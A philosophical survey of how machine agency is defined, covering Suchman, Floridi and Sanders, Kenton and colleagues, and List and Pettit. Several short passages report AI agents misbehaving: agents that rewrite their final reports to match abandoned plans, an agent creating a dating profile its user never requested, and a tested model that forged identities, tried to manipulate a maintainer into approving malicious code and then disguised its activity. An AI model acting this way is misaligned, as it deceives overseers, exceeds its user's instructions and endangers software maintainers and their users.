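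In her first book, Suchman also argued more broadly that a plan is a resource which people consult, adapt and sometimes cite afterwards to explain what happened. AI researchers at the time treated a plan as a specification that determines what an agent does. Suchman says a plan never fully specifies what to do, even when everything goes as expected. People fill the gap with ordinary competence, but in 2021 she wrote that filling it was "a profound, and unsolved, problem for computational machines".

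That now looks too strong. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) examined AI agents that write a plan before they start and a report when they finish. The agents abandoned about a quarter of their stated steps, and this made no difference to whether a human later intervened. They seem to use plans much as Suchman says people do. More worryingly, the more an agent had departed from its plan, the more it reshaped what had happened in its report to fit the plan. Suchman began her 1986 paper with a thought experiment by the sociologist Harvey Sacks about a machine that describes its own operations as it runs, so that onlookers have to compare the description with what they can see it doing. People who use today's agents face the same task, often without being able to watch the machine.

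Suchman's claim in 2021 that her original argument "still holds" is only partly right. The finding about state changes applies to a kind of machine that engineers no longer have to build, while her doubts about machines' ability to notice misunderstandings have held up better. Her political argument against a shared definition doesn't depend on such gaps in machines' abilities, so new models that close them don't weaken it.

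### Who grants agency to machines?

The political argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nothing counts as an actor until someone grants it that status.
2. People do the granting, and people start the projects in which machines come to act.
3. Talk of autonomous machines hides those people, who are in effect the machines' authors.
4. Hiding the authors adds to their power, because nobody can question or hold to account people they can't see.

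If humans and machines have the same kind of agency by definition, talk of autonomous machines looks like plain description, and its authors become harder to notice.

Suchman's argument starts from Latour's definition of an actant, which includes anything to which others grant activity. She asks who those others are. In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, she shares a worry that the sociologist Monica Casper expressed in 1994, that theorists of "nonhuman agency" overlook how things come to count as human or nonhuman. Timaite and Castelle report in *Agents without Agency* that Casper also saw a political danger in attributing agency to things, because it may deflect attention from human power and accountability.

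Timaite and Castelle go further and argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, and sometimes to machines, rather than a property that an individual has. They cite a study in which some people who talked to a chatbot came to regard it as an agent and others did not. *Reassembling Agency* (2025) introduces the term "agencing" for how scientists debate and arrange what humans and machines do. All this is worth studying, but people can disagree about whether something is an agent even if there is a fact of the matter, just as they can disagree about whether a mushroom is edible.

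Treating agency as nothing but attribution would also create a problem for critics of a shared definition. If enough people treated a shopping program as an agent, it would be one, and nobody could say they were mistaken. Timaite and Castelle partly answer this by tying agency to social accountability and discussing it as a kind of licence. A society could then refuse to license machines as agents, even if many people talked to them as if they were. But we would then have to decide which licences to grant, and we would need a reason for refusing this one.

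It is largely true that people start the projects, but this doesn't establish that a machine's agency is borrowed, any more than a child's words are borrowed because other people taught the child to speak. Jack Luo set off the events that led to his dating profile, but that is little evidence of who or what decided to make it.

A shared definition doesn't force anyone to forget a machine's makers either. We can call an employee an agent and still ask who hired her. When Amazon objected to an AI agent shopping on its site, it sued the company behind the agent. Suchman's argument needs the more modest claim that talk of autonomous machines tends to distract people from the machines' makers, which experiments on blame can test. Timaite and Castelle point out that companies may have an incentive to encourage such talk, but that doesn't show that the talk distracts people.

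It is also unclear whether hiding always adds to an author's power. Technology companies put their names on their products and take credit when the products work well. They would gain most by being visible only when things go well. Suchman's argument is more plausible if the authors' power comes from controlling when people notice them.

### Jeeves and the people behind the interface

Suchman's best evidence that talk of machine agency can hide people comes from the software agents that designers began promoting in the 1990s. In *Figuring Service in Discourses of ICT* (Suchman, 2003), she compares them to Jeeves, the valet in P. G. Wodehouse's stories, who anticipates everything his employer could want. She quotes a definition of them as programs that "act autonomously on behalf of the user", though the jobs it lists are simple ones, such as sorting email and scheduling meetings. A 2001 article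 in *Scientific American* described a more ambitious scenario, in which a brother and sister's agents arrange their mother's physiotherapy by checking her insurance, the clinics' ratings and everyone's diaries.

Suchman noticed that designers wanted agents to be autonomous but also "just what we want", and that these aims conflict. Employers have long faced the same tension. An assistant who needs constant instructions saves little time, but one free to use her own judgement may pursue her own interests. The fantasy was a servant with Jeeves's judgement and no desires of his own. Luo's unrequested dating profile suggests that the tension remains with newer technology.

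She also caught designers using inconsistent language. The computer scientist Joseph Bates described cartoon creatures called Woggles, whose "sadness" made them take shorter jumps and move more slowly. He wrote that they had "strong internal emotional states", but that an angry Woggle was creating "an analog of anger". It is hard to see why the anger was only an analogue if the emotional states were real.

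Her larger concern is the workers who disappear from view. She borrows an example from the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles about Janet Freed, the assistant at a series of cybernetics conferences in the 1940s and 1950s. In a photograph of the 1953 meeting, Freed sits with her back to the camera, reaching towards a machine. Hayles imagines one of the men dictating a letter, leaving to catch a plane, and finding the letter on his desk when he returns. From his point of view, he spoke and it happened. Suchman thinks software agents encourage many more of us to see the world that way, although smooth service still depends on growing numbers of human workers.

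In *Agencies in Technology Design*, Suchman also cites the scholar Alexandra Chasin, who observes that a "labour-saving" machine depends on bank staff, programmers and the workers who make the chips. Chasin also found that the numbers of electronic household appliances and domestic workers both rose during the Reagan and Bush presidencies. That counts against the idea that appliances were simply replacing domestic workers, but it doesn't show that one trend caused the other. Chasin mentions the widening gap between rich and poor, which could help explain both.

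These examples show that designers often wrote as if nobody worked behind the interface, but not that readers believed it. Products can also hide labour without anyone calling them agents. Few people who buy a T-shirt know who sewed it, for example. Denying that machines are agents would therefore not reveal who does the work. But the word "agent" may provide a ready answer when people ask who did something. Someone who asks who arranged the mother's appointments can be told "her agent did" and stop asking before they learn about the clinic's receptionist.

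### Drawing the line between people and machines

Suchman came to think that her early critique of intelligent machines had made a humanist mistake. To resist the claims that engineers made for machines, she had relied on a fixed idea of the human as a separate being with special capacities. AI researchers held much the same idea. Suchman points out that their model of a human was "the rational, autonomous individual", and they wanted to build another one. Someone who replies that only humans are truly autonomous individuals has accepted the researchers' picture of people.

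To avoid this, she turned to Karen Barad, a physicist and feminist philosopher. Barad builds on Niels Bohr's view that we cannot fully separate an object from the apparatus we use to observe it. Bohr gave the example of a person in a dark room with a stick. The stick works as part of the person when they grip it firmly to feel their way around, but it is an object they are examining when they hold it loosely to feel its shape. Barad calls drawing the line between observer and object a *cut*. Barad also says "intra-action" instead of "interaction", because "interaction" suggests that the two parties were separate before they met. For Barad, agency consists in the ongoing changes to such arrangements and is "not an attribute" that a person or machine has.

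Dawn Goodwin's study of surgery, which Suchman discusses, illustrates this. As a patient goes under anaesthetic, the work of keeping them alive passes from their body to an arrangement of staff, machines and routines, and later it passes back. In between, the capacity to sustain the patient's life belongs to the whole arrangement. But the participants are still very different, because the patient can die and the anaesthetist can be negligent, while the ventilator can do neither.

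Barad's approach raises a difficulty for Suchman, because it is unclear why a boundary that people made should last. Suchman says that people make the boundary between humans and machines in particular historical circumstances, rather than finding it in nature. But she also treats the asymmetry between them as durable, writing in the 2021 afterword of "enduring differences that matter between persons and machines".

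This is not a contradiction, because things people make can last a long time. Much of the border between Spain and Portugal, for example, has hardly moved for centuries. Barad also insists that these boundaries are not arbitrary, because the material world "kicks back" when we try to rearrange it. Still, people can remake what they have made, and engineers have already removed much of the asymmetry that Suchman found at the copier. She can say that important differences have persisted, but she has no basis for saying that they always will.

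Her later work largely accepts this. In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* she adopts the feminist scholar Sara Ahmed's question, "which differences matter, here?" If the answer depends on the case, then it is a mistake to define humans and machines in advance as either alike or different. This objection applies equally to a shared definition and to one that reserves agency for humans.

Barad's account also fits poorly with the position Lemke reported in 1997. If agency is not an attribute of anyone, then people and machines are on the same footing, much as they are in Lemke's reading of Latour. Suchman can still oppose treating them as interchangeable within the arrangement. She also changes her mind about authors. After reading Barad, she writes that accountability is not a matter of "identifying authorship in any simple sense", but of understanding what an arrangement does and how it distributes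 benefits and harms. This makes sense if a technology has many authors, most of whom get no credit. It is less help to someone who has suffered a particular harm, such as a patient injured under anaesthetic who wants to know who should have checked the ventilator.

### Can a definition be unwise?

A shared definition could be true even if it did all the damage Suchman fears, so calling it "unwise" seems like the wrong kind of objection.

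In "Gender and Race" (2000), the philosopher Sally Haslanger suggests answering this by asking what we want a concept for and which version of it would serve that purpose best. Some definitions already work this way. For example, lawmakers choose the age of legal adulthood rather than discover it, and eighteen is a wiser choice than nine. Haslanger defined "woman" in terms of social subordination because she wanted a concept that would help to identify and fight injustice. Katharine Jenkins objected in 2016 that this definition leaves out some trans women and so serves Haslanger's political aims badly. She did not object to letting such aims influence a definition.

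On this approach, Suchman would have to say what the concept of an agent is for. One plausible purpose is to find out who can explain a harm and put it right. The customer and Perplexity can both do that, at least in principle, but the shopping assistant cannot pay anyone compensation. A definition that put all three in one class would serve this purpose poorly, and its bad effects would be evidence of that. But an engineer may want the concept to predict what a program will do, and a broad definition may serve that purpose well. Suchman's argument gives the engineer no reason to abandon the broad definition, except where people who are trying to assign responsibility adopt it too.

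However, we can choose only which features the word "agent" refers to, not which features a machine has. If the Assistant acts for reasons of its own, calling it a tool won't change that. Some philosophers would say that agency is a real kind of thing, like gold, and that our purposes don't determine what counts as agency any more than they determine what counts as gold. For them, Suchman has at most given a reason to be careful about how we talk.

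Bad effects can also count against a narrow definition. If a machine did something that none of its makers or users had chosen or could have foreseen, a definition that reserved agency for humans might encourage people to blame whichever engineer or user was closest, even though that person had done nothing wrong.

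## Agency defined by observable behaviour

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders proposed treating a machine as the source of a harm without blaming it. This is one way to avoid blaming the nearest engineer for what the machine does. Their definition of an agent mentions only what an observer can detect, so it applies in the same sense to people, companies and software. They called this "mind-less morality", because a moral agent in their sense needs no free will, mental states or responsibility.

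### Three criteria and a point of view

Floridi and Sanders describe anything that changes as a system that moves between states according to rules. To be an agent, a system must have three properties. It has *interactivity* if it and its environment can act on each other, as when it responds to a stimulus by changing state. It has *autonomy* if it can change state without a stimulus. This is much weaker than governing oneself, since a clock that strikes the hour has it. A system has *adaptability* if its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, so that it appears to learn from experience.

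Before applying these tests, an observer has to decide which features to look at. Suppose three people are discussing a used car. A collector mentions that it has had one owner, a mechanic that someone has replaced the engine, and an economist that the spare parts are expensive. Each attends to a different set of features, which Floridi and Sanders call a *level of abstraction*. Formally, it is a finite list of "observables", each of which represents a feature of the system and has a range of possible values. If the only observable is whether something affects its surroundings, a person and an earthquake look alike. Floridi and Sanders think this level leaves out too much, so they add the three criteria.

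The main illustration is Menace, a machine that the AI researcher Donald Michie made out of about 300 matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. Each box stood for a position in the game and held coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator drew a bead at random from the right box and made that move. After each game, the operator changed the number of beads for the moves Menace had made, and Menace eventually stopped losing. The operator removed those beads after a defeat, doubled them after a draw and replaced each with four after a win.

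Someone who watches a single game cannot see Menace learn. Over a whole tournament, its play changes with experience, so it meets all three criteria and is an agent. But an observer who can also look inside the boxes sees that the operator always follows the same rule, drawing a bead at random from the box for that position. Only the number of beads has changed, and the beads are part of Menace's state. At this level, Menace is not adaptable and so is not an agent.

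### A thermostat and two spam filters

More familiar devices behave in the same way, such as a thermostat, a fixed spam filter that junks every message containing the word "lottery", and a learning filter that retrains each night on the messages its user has moved between folders.

| System | What the observer can see | Interactive? | Autonomous? | Adaptable? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Room temperature and heating | Yes | No | No | No |
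| Thermostat | Only its indicator light | No | Yes | No | No |
| Fixed filter | Several weeks of mail | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fixed filter | Several weeks of mail, and the code | Yes | No | No | No |
| Learning filter | One day's mail | Yes | No | No | No |
| Learning filter | Several weeks of mail | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learning filter | Several weeks of mail, the code and the stored data | Yes | Yes | No | No |

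A thermostat switches the heating only in response to the temperature. If the observer can't see the temperature, the thermostat's light goes on and off for no visible reason, so it counts as autonomous under a definition based on observable behaviour. This is odd, because hiding the temperature doesn't make the thermostat any more independent.

The learning filter retrains itself overnight, when no mail is arriving, using the user's corrections, so it passes every test for someone who watches it for a few weeks. A programmer can see that it keeps a count of the words in junk and wanted messages, and that a fixed formula turns these counts into a verdict. Because only the counts change, the filter is no longer adaptable when viewed this way, though it is still autonomous because it retrains itself without a stimulus.

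An observer at the user's level can also be wrong about who is learning. Suppose an engineer at the company behind the fixed filter reads users' complaints and rewrites the rule every month. Users see better sorting after they complain, just as they would with the learning filter, so the fixed filter appears adaptable. The engineer did all the learning, but she is not among the observables at the user's level.

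Today's AI agents raise the same difficulty. A chatbot that only replies to messages is not autonomous at the level of those messages. Jack Luo's agent clearly is autonomous, because it created a dating profile after he had told it only to join some platforms. Its adaptability is less clear. A language model's weights, the numbers set by training, usually stay the same while it works, and what it learns goes into its notes and the record of the conversation. If the observer can read those notes, they are part of the agent's state, like Menace's beads; otherwise the agent seems to change its own rules.

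### From agents to moral agents

Floridi and Sanders count an action as a moral matter if it can cause moral good or evil, and an agent as a moral agent if it can perform such actions. This definition needs an account of good and evil that doesn't already assume a human wrongdoer. Philosophers traditionally divide evils into moral ones, which people cause, such as war and torture, and natural ones, such as floods. In an earlier paper, *Artificial Evil* (2001), Floridi and Sanders argued that software produces cases that don't fit this division, and they defined good and evil in a way that doesn't require a sentient being to be involved.

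Floridi and Sanders defend their definition of a moral agent with a thought experiment. An observer watches two carers, H and W, through a camera in a hospital. One is human and the other is a machine. Both respond to the patient, make their own decisions and change their methods based on the results. H kills the patient, while W cures her. Floridi and Sanders argue that if the observer cannot tell which carer is the human, she should accept that both are moral agents.

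The thought experiment shows that H and W look the same on camera, but the difference between them could still matter. A good forgery looks like a banknote from across the room, but a bank would still examine it more closely. Floridi and Sanders anticipate several versions of this objection. If a critic says that machines have no goals, they answer that an observer could add goal-directed behaviour to the list of observables, and both carers could show it. If the critic says that machines have no intentions, they answer that nobody can look directly into a mind, human or otherwise, so a definition should not depend on what is inside one.

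They answer the objection that machines are not free by saying that these systems are not deterministic and could have acted differently had they chosen differently. This is their weakest answer, because anyone who thinks a machine is not free will also doubt that it chooses.

They then propose a way to tell good agents from bad ones. A *threshold function* takes the values of all the observables and returns a single value, and people agree on a *tolerance*, the highest value they will accept. If *f* is the function, *o(t)* the observables at time *t*, and *k* the tolerance, then an agent is morally good if *f(o(t)) ≤ k* at every time *t*, and morally evil if any of its actions pushes the value above *k*.

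For a spam filter, the function could be the percentage of messages it puts in the wrong folder. If we set the tolerance at 2% and the filter misplaces 12 of 1,000 messages, its error rate is 1.2% and it is a good agent. But one of those 12 messages might have been about a hospital appointment, and it counts the same as a lost newsletter unless someone has given it more weight in the function. People choose both the function and the tolerance, and nearly all the ethical thinking goes into those choices.

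The rule is also harsh on people, since one sufficiently bad act would make someone evil. Floridi and Sanders accept that, in general, thresholds for moral agents are only partly quantifiable and usually rest on some form of consensus.

### Accountable but not to blame

The objection they take most seriously is that a machine cannot be responsible for what it does. They agree that praising or blaming a program would be ridiculous, but they distinguish *responsibility* from *accountability*. An agent is accountable for any good or evil of which it is the source, but it is responsible only if it also had the relevant intentions or other mental states. Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother without knowing who they were, is accountable but not responsible for what he did. Similarly, a search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing child is accountable for something good, even though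 to the dog it was a game.

Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, observes that this approach lowers the threshold for moral agency and gives up the intuition that humans are special. But it gives up less than it seems to. Moral agency in the usual sense includes being open to blame, and Floridi and Sanders deny that anyone should blame the machines they call moral agents. Many of their opponents therefore disagree with them mainly about what "moral agency" means. They also use "accountable" in an unusual sense, since most people would expect an accountable official to answer questions about what she did, and the spam filter cannot do that.

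Floridi and Sanders propose sanctions for artificial agents, modelled on how societies treat people who break the rules. Monitoring and repair would replace social disapproval, disconnecting the program from the network would replace prison, and deleting it without a backup would replace the death penalty. They point out that antivirus software already does something similar when it repairs, quarantines or deletes an infected file.

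*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test, run and reported by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 model created several fake identities and tried to manipulate a software maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, the model altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Under the 2004 definition, the model is accountable for the deception, and its developers could retrain or restrict it before anyone had worked out which human, if any, was at fault. Floridi and Sanders regard this as a major advantage because it removes the pressure to find a guilty person where there may be none, a situation now called a responsibility gap.

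But the developers could act just as quickly if they thought of the model as a faulty product. Car companies recall defective brakes without treating them as moral agents. Floridi and Sanders compare re-engineering a harmful program to building higher banks along a river, which isn't a punishment. The sanctions make sense, but they don't depend on putting the machine in the same moral class as its makers.

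### Whoever picks the level picks the verdict

Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller argued in "Un-making Artificial Moral Agents" (2008) that levels of abstraction cannot settle whether computers are moral agents. A supporter can choose a level at which a computer counts as one, and an opponent can choose a level at which it doesn't. They also thought some levels dangerous because these levels hide the people who make and run the system, just as the user's level hid the engineer who kept rewriting the fixed filter. Johnson herself holds that computers are moral entities but not moral agents.

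In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), Frances Grodzinsky, Miller and Marty Wolf used the method to argue against its inventors. They contrasted the user's level with the designer's, and imagined a program as a table of what to do in each situation. If the program cannot alter its table, the designer can see that it is not like a human agent, even if the user can't, and the designer is fully responsible for what it does. A program that could rewrite its entire table might meet the 2004 conditions for moral agency, but they argued that its designer would still have a strong moral responsibility for it, because she chose to release something that could rewrite itself.

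Floridi and Sanders deny that the choice of a level of abstraction is arbitrary. They argue that we can judge which level suits a given purpose by comparing how informative the levels are, how much they explain and how well they fit the data. For most modern software, they favour a level that hides the code, because users cannot see it. But then whether a company's spam filter counts as an agent would depend on whether the company publishes the code.

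The reply is stronger if we ask why someone wants to know whether the filter is an agent. A user who only wants to predict where her mail will go can watch the learning filter for a few weeks and treat it as an agent. An investigator who wants to know why it lost the hospital letter, and who should fix it, needs to see the code and the people who maintain it. Neither choice is arbitrary, but we now can't say whether the filter is an agent without specifying a purpose, and Floridi and Sanders accept that nothing is an agent independently of some level of abstraction. This doesn't make everything an agent, since a magnetic knife rack, for example, isn't one at any level they recognise.

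A sufficiently detailed description of a human brain would presumably show learning as a series of state changes under fixed physical laws. At that level of description, humans would no longer count as adaptable, just as Menace doesn't. This dependence on the level of description affects humans and machines alike, so it doesn't undermine a shared definition. But it does make the definition a poor basis for blame, because whether someone deserves punishment should not depend on how much of their brain the judge can observe.

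### Changing the consequences

A more recent approach tests systems by intervening on them. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as something that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions had different effects.

One of their examples is a mouse looking for cheese on a slippery floor. The researchers draw a causal model, a diagram of what affects what. The mouse's decision affects where it ends up, which affects whether it gets the cheese. They then add *mechanism variables*, which represent what governs each step: the mouse's policy, how slippery the floor is, and where the cheese tends to be. If the mouse changes direction when the cheese is moved, its policy depended on what its actions would achieve. An algorithm can use the results of such interventions to work out which parts of the diagram are agents.

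This test reveals a difference that a recording of a system's behaviour might not show. If a heater were rewired to cool the room, its thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, so the thermostat is not an agent. But Kenton and colleagues point out that the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. They say much the same about AI systems that learn by trial and error and then stop learning, because the training process adapts to consequences but the finished policy generally doesn't.

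The filters would also respond differently if a fault started sending everything marked as junk to the inbox. The fixed filter would keep marking messages as before, while the learning filter would probably reverse its labels after enough corrections, provided that it learned from "wrong folder" feedback. An AI agent built on a language model can sometimes adapt within a single task, for instance by changing its approach when a command has the opposite of the expected effect. It may then pass the test even though its training has finished.

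This definition improves on the 2004 one because it doesn't depend on whether a company publishes its code, but it still depends on how the researcher describes the system. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) observes that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. We can draw essentially the same causal model of the mouse with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds an agent only in the version that has them. The algorithm also requires the researcher to identify beforehand which variables represent what an agent wants, and it is too theoretical to apply in practice. The 2024 paper proposes a measure that uses only ordinary causal models, so the researcher no longer has to choose whether to include mechanism variables.

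David Abel and colleagues think that some such choice is unavoidable. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), they argue that we can attribute agency to a system only relative to a *reference frame*, a set of four commitments that the observer has to make. Each commitment settles whether the system has one of four properties that they consider essential to agency:

- It is an individual, with a boundary between itself and its environment.
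- It is the source of its actions.
- It has goals or norms of its own.
- It adapts.

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity was partly about the agent's boundary, that is, whether the shopping Assistant belonged with the customer, whose computer it ran on, or with the company that supplied it. One could also draw the boundary around the language model alone. Likewise, whether the Assistant is the source of a purchase depends on which causes we include and how far back we trace them. We could say that almost anything has a goal, even that a rock aims to stay where it is, unless we decide which goals count. As with Menace, whether the Assistant adapts depends on what we count as its rule and what we count as its state.

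A property can be real even if it is relative to a frame. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 miles an hour relative to the track, and both are facts. Physicists can calculate one speed from the other, but nobody has a comparable formula for converting a verdict about agency from one frame to another. Abel and colleagues also call the choice of each commitment arbitrary, which goes further than Floridi and Sanders, who think that a purpose can make one level better than another. The two positions may be compatible, because nothing about the Assistant itself determines where to draw its boundary, but a court deciding who needed Amazon's permission has good reason to choose one boundary over another.

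### Floridi's later view

Floridi has since applied his account to language models. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), he argued that they separate the ability to act from any need to be intelligent or to understand. Some critics had compared the models to parrots that repeat text without understanding it, but Floridi found this only partly helpful, mainly because the models combine their material in new ways. He also stressed that they were brittle. For example, ChatGPT failed to answer "Laura" when asked for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter.

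He has kept to this position. The abstract of his Moritz College of Law lecture, *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, describes AI as "a radically new kind of agency", in which systems solve problems and shape outcomes without understanding or intending anything. In a chapter of the 2026 collection *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that agency should be central to how we define AI. The editors, Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli, paired his chapter with one by Nyholm, who considers it an open question whether AI systems are agents in any philosophically interesting sense and would define AI in other terms.

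Machine agency can be radically new and still be agency in the same sense as human agency, just as electric cars were a new kind of car but didn't change the meaning of "car". Floridi's claim that AI has separated agency from intelligence also makes sense only if machines now have, without intelligence, the same agency that people have with it. Fourie's account of the 2026 chapter supports this reading. It describes a spectrum that starts with interactivity, adds autonomy and adaptability in more sophisticated forms, and ends with internal mental states, so humans and machines occupy different places on one scale.

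That makes the definition shared, but also less demanding than in 2004, when Floridi and Sanders required all three properties and so excluded the thermostat. If interactivity alone is enough for the lowest form of agency, a thermostat qualifies. *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* responds to Floridi by arguing for a narrower concept, on which an agent is something that things can be "up to". This seems to exclude the thermostat again.

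Floridi's later arguments are also in tension with his earlier ones. In 2004, he and Sanders set aside questions about a machine's inner states because an observer cannot check them. Yet Floridi now asserts that AI systems have no understanding or intentions. If his evidence is their mistakes, it is getting weaker, since current models can easily answer the question about Laura's mother's only daughter. If he means that they would lack understanding however well they behaved, he needs to explain what else understanding requires, which he cannot learn from observable behaviour.

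## Agency defined by beliefs, goals and reasons

Floridi and Sanders kept a system's inner states out of their definition of an agent. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit put them at the centre of theirs. In *Group Agency* (2011), they define an agent as a system with three features:

- It has *representational states*, which depict how things are in its environment.
- It has *motivational states*, which specify how it requires things to be.
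- It can process both kinds of state, so that it intervenes suitably when the environment doesn't match what it requires.

*A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) describes a functional conception of agency, in which a state counts as a belief or a goal because of what it does in the system. This conception is close to Davidson's pairing of beliefs with desires, but it doesn't require the states to be made of anything in particular.

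List and Pettit give the example of a small robot that wheels around a tabletop. When it detects a cylinder lying on its side, it sets the cylinder upright. Near the edge of the table, it sometimes knocks one off. We treat that as a mistake, not a second goal, because the way the robot moves its arms suggests it was trying to do something else. The definition therefore separates what an agent aims at from what it merely brings about.

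List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, accepts that we can interpret even a thermostat as meeting the conditions for agency, since it registers the actual temperature, stores a target and switches the heating to bring the room to that target. Floridi and Sanders excluded the thermostat because it doesn't learn. List includes it and places agents on a spectrum from very basic ones to human beings.

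Daniel Dennett's test for agency is weaker still. We take what he calls the *intentional stance* towards something when we predict its behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and acts on them sensibly. Chess players do this when they expect a computer to protect its queen, although they know nothing about its code. For Dennett, anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is an intentional system by definition. A volcano isn't one, because we predict it better from the laws of physics.

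List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, prefers to treat successful prediction as evidence of agency. *Can AI systems have free will?* compares successful prediction to a driving licence, which is good evidence that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself. The difference matters for, say, a delivery robot that a person steers by remote control. We could predict its route by assuming that it wants to reach the customer, so on a literal reading of Dennett's test it is an intentional system. On List's definition, the robot is not an agent, because the relevant beliefs and goals belong to the person steering it.

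### From companies to machines

List and Pettit developed their definition to show that some groups are agents, but List also applies it to AI. The argument that leads from companies to machines goes roughly like this:

1. A well-organised company has representational and motivational states and acts on both, so it is an agent.
2. What makes it an agent is its organisation, not its biology.
3. Some machines are organised in the relevant way.
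4. Therefore, those machines are agents in the same sense as companies and people.

List says that agency can run on biological, electronic or social "hardware", and suggests that we can think of a company as an AI system whose hardware is social.

List supports the first premise by looking at how social scientists explain behaviour. Economists treat firms as pursuing profit based on what they believe about the market, and theorists of the Cold War treated the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. He argues that if we can't explain something's behaviour without attributing agency to it, we have a provisional reason to believe it really is an agent, just as we believe in gravity because explanations in physics depend on it. The pedestrians who happen to be on a street don't pass this test as a group, because attributing a goal to the whole crowd doesn't explain their movements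 any better.

However, not all economists take their models so literally. In "The Methodology of Positive Economics" (1953), Milton Friedman defended the assumption that firms maximise profit by arguing that it predicts well. He noted that we could also predict where leaves will grow on a tree by supposing that each leaf tries to get as much sunlight as possible, but few people would conclude that leaves want anything. List can reply that botanists can explain the leaves in other ways, so the supposition is useful but not indispensable. But then he needs to show that economists couldn't also explain firms in other ways, such as by describing what their managers and shareholders want.

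His best evidence is that a group can reach a conclusion that none of its members accepts. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable only if he did the act, the contract prohibited it, and the contract was valid.

| Question | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did he do it? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
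| Did the contract prohibit it? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Was the contract valid? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is he liable? | No | No | No | No |

If the court votes on the three background questions and derives its verdict from the results, it will find the defendant liable, even though every judge thinks he isn't liable. List cites mathematical results showing that a group can't in general be rational if its view on each question depends only on what its members think about that question, as it does under majority voting.

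So a group's view is not always a summary of its members' views. But we can explain the verdict by saying that three people voted and a rule combined their votes. It is not obvious what we would add by saying that the court *believes* the defendant is liable. The case for attributing beliefs to a group is stronger when it has to keep its decisions consistent over many years, as its members change, and uses its earlier conclusions as premises for later ones.

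The second premise is harder to establish from companies alone, because every company is made up of people. Companies show that an agent doesn't need a single brain of its own, but not that an agent could exist without any brains. List considers a version of this worry, that a company may respond to moral reasons only because its members do. He replies that it matters only whether the company responds, not how, and that a machine would need a different mechanism. That may be right, but it relies on *functionalism*, the view that mental states are defined by what they do, not what they are made of. Someone who rejects functionalism about machines can still accept that companies are agents.

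### Whose intentions are they?

In "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979), Peter French explained how a corporation can turn many people's choices into its own through what he called an *internal decision structure*. This structure consists of a chart of who answers to whom and rules for what counts as a corporate decision. According to Fourie, French thought it subordinates and combines the intentions and acts of individuals.

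French imagined three executives deciding whether the oil company Gulf should join a uranium cartel. Each might have private reasons for their vote. But French argued that if they follow the company's procedures and the decision fits its established policy, we can also truthfully say that Gulf joined the cartel for reasons of its own. As with the switch and the burglar, a single event has more than one description, and French added that different descriptions can involve different agents' intentions.

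Manuel Velasquez has long opposed this view. In 1983 he argued that a corporation's actions always originate in its members, and that the corporation only carries out and shapes what they intend. In 2003 he added a distinction between *intrinsic* and *as-if* intentions. A person's intentions are intrinsic because they literally reside in a conscious mind. A corporation's intentions are only as-if, either because it behaves rather like something that has intentions or because somebody has decided to treat it that way. On this view, making corporations legal persons is a decision of this kind rather than a discovery that they really have intentions.

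List answers this kind of objection in a reply to Anthony Quinton, who called talk of a group's attitudes a metaphor for its members' attitudes. He argues partly that social scientists can't do without such talk. He also compares a company with a human body. A woman's actions depend on her muscles and her cerebellum (a part of the brain that helps to coordinate movement), but they are still her actions, not theirs. They would still be hers if some other agent took over the work of her cerebellum. Similarly, an action can depend entirely on a company's members and still be the company's.

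This is a good answer to Velasquez's claim about where actions originate, but a weaker one to his claim about consciousness. He could accept that Gulf joined the cartel and still deny that it intended to in the way a person would. To answer that, List has to deny that intentions require a conscious mind. His denial has some merit, because an intention doesn't have to be conscious all the time. A surgeon in a dreamless sleep still intends to operate in the morning. But Velasquez could respond that the surgeon can bring her plan to mind when she wakes up, whereas only Gulf's employees can bring Gulf's plan to mind.

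The objection that a company's members are the ones who really act doesn't apply to an AI system, which has no members. List points out that people make up a company but only design an AI system and set it running. Critics do say that an AI system's makers assign its goals, but that is a different objection. The objection about consciousness applies to machines in full. If only a conscious being can have goals, an unconscious machine has none, no matter how closely its organisation resembles a company's.

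### Which machines act for reasons?

Even if organisation is what matters, we still need to know which machines have the right kind. Patrick Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that only systems trained by *reinforcement learning* are agents. Such a system tries things out and receives a reward signal that depends on the results. In *supervised learning*, by contrast, a system learns from examples that come with correct answers, such as photographs labelled "dog" or "cat".

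Both methods teach a system to respond selectively to its inputs, and Butlin thinks this is enough to satisfy the criteria for agency proposed by the philosopher Fred Dretske. But reinforcement learning also teaches a system to choose outputs that help it get something later. A robot in a maze may learn to walk away from the exit, because the only path to it starts in the other direction. What the robot does now affects what it will see next, and it learns to take advantage of this. A program that labels photographs in a fixed set doesn't learn this, because labeling one photograph "dog" doesn't change which photograph comes next.

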